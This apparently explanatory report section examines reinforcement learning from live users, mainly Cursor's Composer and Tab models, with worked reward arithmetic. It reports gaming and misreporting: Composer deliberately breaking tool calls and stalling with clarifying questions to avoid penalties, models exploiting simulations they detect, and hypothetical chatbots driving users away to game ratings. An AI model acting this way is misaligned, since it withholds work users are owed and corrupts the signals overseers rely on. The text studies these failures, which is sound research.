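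Reward-seeking may grow because asking what the grader will check can help with every task, while a trick for one kind of coding problem helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from 2026, turns this into a prediction by describing training on many tasks at once, where practice on one can also strengthen a habit on the others. As an invented example, suppose training once on a task doubles the odds of a trick for that task and multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.1 on every task. The trick spreads faster if there is only one task, but training once on each of 20 tasks multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, on every task, while the odds of each trick only double.

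The prediction assumes that thinking about the grader brings some advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that is thinking about its grader. These assumptions may be wrong. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks too, so varied training should also strengthen abilities that developers want.

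Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. That would be awkward for developers, who usually add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

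But reward-seeking does not grow in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test of opposite beliefs on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so it is not yet clear which difference matters. Because Olmo's versions are public, other researchers can vary its training and look for the point at which reward-seeking appears.

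## A coding assistant retrained every few hours: learning from live users

A company with enough users can train a model on their real reactions instead of simulated ones. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method in unusual detail. Composer talks with programmers and learns from what they do next, though it isn't meant to persuade anyone. Twice it learned to avoid penalties by doing less of its job.

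### The five-hour loop

A programmer tells Composer in plain language what to change, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. It learns most of these skills on simulated tasks. The company then repeats these steps with real users:

1. Cursor releases the current version of the model to people who use the "Auto" setting, which picks a model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond to its work.
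3. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters.
5. Cursor tests the new version for signs that it has got worse. One of the tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so a user may work with several versions in a day.

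Step 3 is difficult because real use rarely produces a numerical reward, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out. Most of the feedback is text, such as complaints and error messages. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its software. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the model's changes still in the user's code after a fixed time. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next messages for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

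Composer's rewards may well resemble these measures, but Cursor has not published the formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward. In an earlier team discussion summarised by ZenML, Cursor's staff also considered whether users switch to another model or leave altogether. They were wary of thumbs-up ratings, which over-represent people who like to give them.

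### Why fresh data help

Jackson and colleagues write that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Live training needs no simulated person, and it also avoids the problem of models sometimes detecting that they are in a simulation. Cassano said that when Composer detects this, it tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation.

Live training also avoids the main problem of offline learning, because users react to the current model's own replies. The importance weights needed for the charity recordings would all be 1 here, so a plain average is correct.

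The policy gradient theorem turns such averages into a rule for training:

gradient of the average reward = average of [reward × ∇ log policy(reply)]

The term ∇ log policy(reply) is the direction to move the parameters to make that reply more probable. Training moves them in that direction when the reward is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. The average must be over replies from the current policy, so the data start to go out of date as soon as training changes the model.

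Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion is worth

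0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore earns more reward by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

### What remains hard

Live rewards are noisy. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which choices helped. A real user sees only one attempt, which may succeed because the task was easy or fail because the request made no sense. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open imitation of Tab's training that had to drop GRPO for this reason.

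Cursor makes up for the noise with very large batches of data. According to Cassano, its processors sit idle for long periods while it waits for users to generate the data. A product with few users couldn't be trained this way. Neither could a bad product, because people would stop using it and give no feedback, so live training can only improve a model that is already good.

Fast retraining also limits which results the model can learn from. Users now react within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours before anyone checks on them. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Cursor will have to either wait longer for that feedback or train on older data, which the researchers say makes over-optimisation more likely. Even a loop of five days instead of five hours would miss a security flaw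 discovered the following year.

A reward at the end of a long task also doesn't show which step went wrong. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one failed command among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

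### A small measured gain

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

They give no sample sizes or margins of error. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits previously stayed in place, the gain is 1.8 percentage points. By the formula used for the petitions, a test would need about 7,700 edits in each group to detect that reliably, which is not many for a company of Cursor's size. The gains may well be real, but modest. If the test's measures resemble the ones the model was trained to improve, it has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of ChatGPT in April 2025.

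It is unclear whether newer models in Cursor learn this way. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on many kinds of task for a model now offered in the editor, but does not mention learning from live users.

### Failing on purpose

Composer acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

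Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the policy gradient formula, discarding an attempt has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so breaking the call is better:

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

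Broken calls never earned a positive reward, but they could still become more common. Training kept making real attempts at hard tasks less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, the lost probability could move to broken calls. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the rate of broken calls would rise from 1% to 80% on the hard tasks and fall almost to zero on the easy ones, a selective pattern similar to that of the simulated therapist's bad advice.

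The average recorded reward would also rise. With 50 tasks of each kind, a model that attempts all 100 solves 50 and earns an average reward of 0. A model that breaks every call on the hard tasks solves only 40, but its average recorded reward is 0.6.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call scores −1, a real attempt is always at least as good, but at −0.5 the model would still score higher on average by making a broken call whenever a real attempt had less than a 25% chance of success.

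### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

This habit is harder to correct because clarifying questions are often useful. On the same scale, an edit with a 40% chance of success is worth −0.2, and a question is worth 0. If the answer raises the chance to 80%, the edit becomes worth 0.6. If the answer doesn't change the chance of success, another question still scores higher than an edit, and the model can keep asking for as long as the user keeps answering.

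Penalising the model for every question it asks would push it towards guessing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for cases where the user asks a question and doesn't want any code changed. Another option is to score the whole task, giving the model's question the same reward as the eventual edit and counting a task the user abandons as a failure. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward and stabilised the rate of editing, but do not give the new formula.

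Avoiding risky edits can also improve a measure like the one in the A/B test. Suppose users keep 90% of 70 routine edits and 50% of 30 risky ones, for a total of 78 out of 100. If the model stops making the risky edits, the share kept rises from 78% to 90%, but the number kept falls from 78 to 63. The number of kept edits per request would be harder to improve this way.

### Outcomes that nobody records

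In both cases, the model did better by producing no result than by producing a bad one. Tab's reward of 0 for silence deliberately creates the same incentive, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, whereas someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs an answer.

Developers can create the loophole when they filter their training data. Some teams discard attempts that exceed the maximum length, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a study in which this made the model's output grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them in small trials and kept them.

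In persuasion, results are often missing because the user has left. Users who drop out of coaching already distort its average results, and a policy trained on those averages could learn to make them leave. Suppose a fund-raising chatbot learns only from conversations that reach the question of how much to give, and refusals count against it. It would score higher by irritating likely refusers until they quit before that question. A chatbot trained on ratings at the end of a conversation could likewise score higher by driving unhappy users away before they give one.

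The safest rule is to give every conversation a result once it has started. In the petition experiments, an unfinished form counted as no signature. Ratings are harder, because a missing rating doesn't show what the user thought. RLinf's version of the code editor records a rejection if the user does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds. That closes the loophole, but it also penalises good suggestions when the user is reading carefully or has stepped away.

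### Do real users expose a bad reward?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object. The researchers write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps them improve the system.

Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users must have noticed when Composer failed to act or kept asking questions, but their annoyance did not lower its reward enough to stop the behaviour. Cursor's engineers caught the decline in editing through monitoring. Monitoring also worked in simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, where Cursor's tools detected the model recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it again.

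Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward does not capture what users want. Users can help reveal this mismatch only if they recognise the failure and the company hears about it.

Programming is a favourable case for learning from users because code often fails visibly. If an application crashes, the programmer has good evidence that the model was wrong, however confident it sounded. But people can still miss serious problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a reward based on whether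 edits stay in the code would count edits with unnoticed flaws as successes, and one based on follow-up messages could favour a model that sounds sure its code works.

The argument is weaker when the model can change the beliefs that users rely on to judge it. The users with the most to report may then be the least likely to report it, like Allan Brooks while he still believed ChatGPT, or the simulated travellers steered away from a failed booking.

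Users' public complaints can still expose a problem that their ratings don't show, as they did with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. But a model that flattered only the few users who believed it would have drawn fewer complaints.

### Whether users have agreed

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, said in the podcast that live training effectively means running A/B tests on users, so the model has to meet a higher standard than in a simulation.

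Academic studies of persuasion have stricter rules. A University of Oxford ethics committee approved the contest between AI and professional persuaders. All participants gave informed consent, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also had ethical approval and explicit consent for their trial of ChatGPT, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants who completed the trial received $100.

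According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on data from users who have "Privacy Mode" on. If it is off, Cursor may use a user's code, prompts and actions in the editor. Cursor turns the mode on by default for teams, but individuals have to turn it on in the settings. The training data may therefore over-represent individuals, whose work and habits can differ from those of large companies.

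Leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of consent, since many people never look at it. Privacy Mode also controls what happens to users' data, and Cursor does not describe it as a way to avoid trial versions of the model. RLinf suggests starting live training with users who have opted in to experiments. These users may not be typical, but they would know they were taking part in an experiment.

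A bad edit usually wastes some of a programmer's time, and they can undo it. The same training loop in a companion app or a therapy chatbot would test new ways of influencing people every few hours. Users would need to know which of their reactions count as success, as well as that the company may use their data to improve its models. They should also be able to refuse the experiment without losing the service.
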